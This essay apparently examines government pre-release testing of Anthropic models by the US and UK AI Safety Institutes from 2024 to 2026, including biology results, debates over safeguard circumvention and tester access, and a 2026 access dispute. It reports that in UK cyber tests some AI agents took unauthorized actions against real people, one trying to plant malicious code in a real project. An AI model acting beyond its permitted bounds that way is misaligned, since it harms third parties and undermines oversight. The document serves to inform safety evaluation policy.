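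Even a perfectly measured result would not cover everything a real project involves. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain, and they split the work into separate tasks. Both choices made the work easier than a real project would be. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A more determined or practised user might have got more help.

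Trials like this are also too slow to guide a release decision. METR, a research organization that worked on the trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million (METR, 2026). Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a useful guide. It also notes that this trial covered only novices attempting established lab work. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts develop something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

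## How observers received the report, and what became of joint testing

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of US AISI, called the test of the upgraded Sonnet the most comprehensive government-led safety evaluation to date. Her claim fits the breadth of the work better than its depth, since US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary. Anthropic also welcomed the test.

The report came out two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. FedScoop, a news site covering federal government technology, reported doubts about US AISI's future under the incoming administration. The institute had grown out of an executive order by President Biden, which a new president could revoke.

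MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks, described the testing as parallel, and noted that only the American biology results had appeared. Few biosecurity or policy writers discussed those results in detail.

### The case for alarm

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published the fullest response, *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), a day after the report came out. The group noted that, with software tools, the model had matched and sometimes exceeded human experts in working with DNA and protein sequences, and warned that this skill could help someone manipulate pathogens or engineer harmful agents. It also discussed both institutes' finding that users could often get around the model's safeguards.

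The group wrote, "Dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms are a terrible combination." It argued that if human biologists offered to design a virus for terrorists free of charge, the country would have a national security crisis. It also said that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and its successors delayed. It added that Anthropic had a reputation for taking more care than its rivals, so other companies' models might be worse. At a minimum, the group wanted Congress to formally authorise US AISI to continue its research and support the development of safety standards.

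The group described the sequence result accurately but left out the model's poor scores on cloning and lab protocols. A biologist who designs a virus needs those skills too, so the comparison with biologists volunteering their services to terrorists goes well beyond what US AISI measured.

The argument also has a gap between its two halves. The sequence questions were ordinary research tasks, which a model will normally answer for anyone, so defeating its safeguards adds nothing to that skill. Safeguards matter for plainly dangerous requests, and the institutes published no evidence of how much the model could help with those in biology. To show that the combination was dangerous, a tester would have to get past the safeguards and then measure how useful the model's answers were for a harmful task. UK AISI's unpublished biology findings may bear on this, but the group could not have seen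 them.

A different problem with the recall comparison is that the upgraded Sonnet had not failed any test. US AISI and UK AISI set no pass mark, and they noted that companies may have other measures against misuse besides the safeguards being tested.

The group's request to Congress is more convincing than its interpretation of the biology results. A reader who found the scores reassuring could still want the next test to go ahead. In November 2024, further testing depended on voluntary agreements with two companies and on an institute whose future was in doubt.

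### The worry that testers see too little

The opposite criticism was that the tests might miss real dangers. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the June release, suspected that Anthropic had given UK AISI only the shallowest kind of access to the original model. He would not be surprised if such testers missed dangerous capabilities that users later found, since users have far more time and can try techniques invented after the testing. He contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

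The filters matter because testers can mistake a refusal for an inability to answer. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 sensitive questions but refuses half of the 100, regardless of whether it could answer them. A tester who counts only correct answers will record about 30. Someone who later gets past the refusals could get about 60 correct answers, twice as many as the test recorded.

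Stein-Perlman had no direct evidence about UK AISI's access. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned any deeper access it had granted, and he noted that the company's model card described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. The card is short, so its not mentioning deeper access is weak evidence, but nothing in it contradicts him.

The refusals that concerned him were probably a minor problem for the American biology questions in the October joint test, which asked about everyday laboratory work. They would have mattered much more in any British tests of sensitive knowledge. The point about time applied to both US AISI and UK AISI, as they acknowledged, and o1's cloning results a month later supported it.

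### Deeper access in 2025

The institutes' second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, was narrower than the first. It covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes again ran separate tests and gave the developer their initial findings before release.

By September 2025, the work had grown from consultations into an ongoing partnership in which both governments' teams could test Anthropic's systems at various stages of development, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, each team tested several versions of the software Anthropic uses to detect and block attempts to bypass its safeguards.

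The access Anthropic described went a long way towards meeting Stein-Perlman's objection:

- The testers received versions of the models with full safeguards, with partial safeguards and with none.
- Some versions would answer requests that the public model refuses, so the teams could measure capabilities without refusals getting in the way.
- Anthropic shared internal documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about.
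- The testers could see the scores that the blocking software gave to each exchange.

The teams were in daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases. Anthropic reported that the teams' findings led it to fix specific weaknesses and, in one case, to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but its account is specific and includes failures of its own systems.

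The public learned less from this work than from the 2024 reports. Anthropic wrote mainly about safeguards and gave no biology scores. The AI Security Institute, as UK AISI was by then called, said its work on safeguards was meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. Testers can do both without publishing a model's scores on biology questions.

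The two governments continued their technical cooperation into 2026. In July, a ten-member network that included both met in Seoul to discuss how to evaluate AI systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network had just completed its first guidance on best practice, but an institute can make only limited use of shared methods if it does not have access to the model.

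### A model the British did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI to test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing the most advanced models. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

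This loss mattered for biology in particular. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Mythos allows vetted researchers to do sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Fable blocks. Anthropic made Fable generally available but offered Mythos only to selected American organizations. UK AISI could presumably study Fable once it was public, but testers need the version with fewer blocks to learn what the model can do in biology. Ticong points out that they also need it before launch, while the company can still change the safeguards.

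One possible explanation, given the timing, was UK AISI's August report that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people during its cyber tests. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5, the model before Mythos 5.1, was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it found no real-world harm.

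Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of this work around the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. These pauses concerned cyber security, so they do not explain why UK AISI could not run biology tests on Mythos 5.1.

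A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, not from the American center that had been UK AISI's partner in 2024. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

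The official also said the policy had applied to "every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected US organizations. The official's statement is consistent with this if American officials finished reviewing Mythos 5 before the British tests began. Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, but it declined to comment to Politico, so its reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 remain uncertain.

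Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) linked the request to these releases and counted Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to UK AISI.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

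Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its access and said that the two governments had worked closely to preserve it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

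Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The real gap was longer, because UK AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks before Politico's story. Narayan's assurance was also about future access, and did not establish that the institute had since received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September.

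UK AISI moved quickly to show that its partnerships were intact. On the day of Narayan's announcement, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the American center, under its newest name, as a technical partner. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out an agreement, renewed a day later, for the British and Canadian institutes to share information and explore coordinated evaluations. Canada can contribute staff and methods, but not the American models at issue in September.

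The American government had more models to examine than in 2024, because Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to reviews before release. It is less clear what outsiders will learn from these reviews. Ruberry noted growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's security framework for AI.

### Voluntary access and the argument over a law

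Two years after the joint report, UK AISI still could not compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and doing more research on ways to verify what AI systems are doing. Both proposals would make the institute less vulnerable to a decision in Washington, but the government would not learn from them what an unreleased model can do in biology.

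On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, included independent testing in a broader plan. He told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI had warned him by letter the day before that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute stressed that it was highly uncertain. The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

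Burnham proposed four principles for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he suggested placing these experts inside the companies. That would give them far more time with a model than the institutes had with the upgraded Sonnet, but he did not specify who would choose the experts or whether they could publish their findings.

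A week later the government ruled out one way of securing this access. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported on 7 December that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it regulated alone.

The events of September weaken that argument, because Britain lost early access to new models without having passed any such law. A British law might also achieve little by itself. If it required tests only for models offered in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to organizations in the United States.
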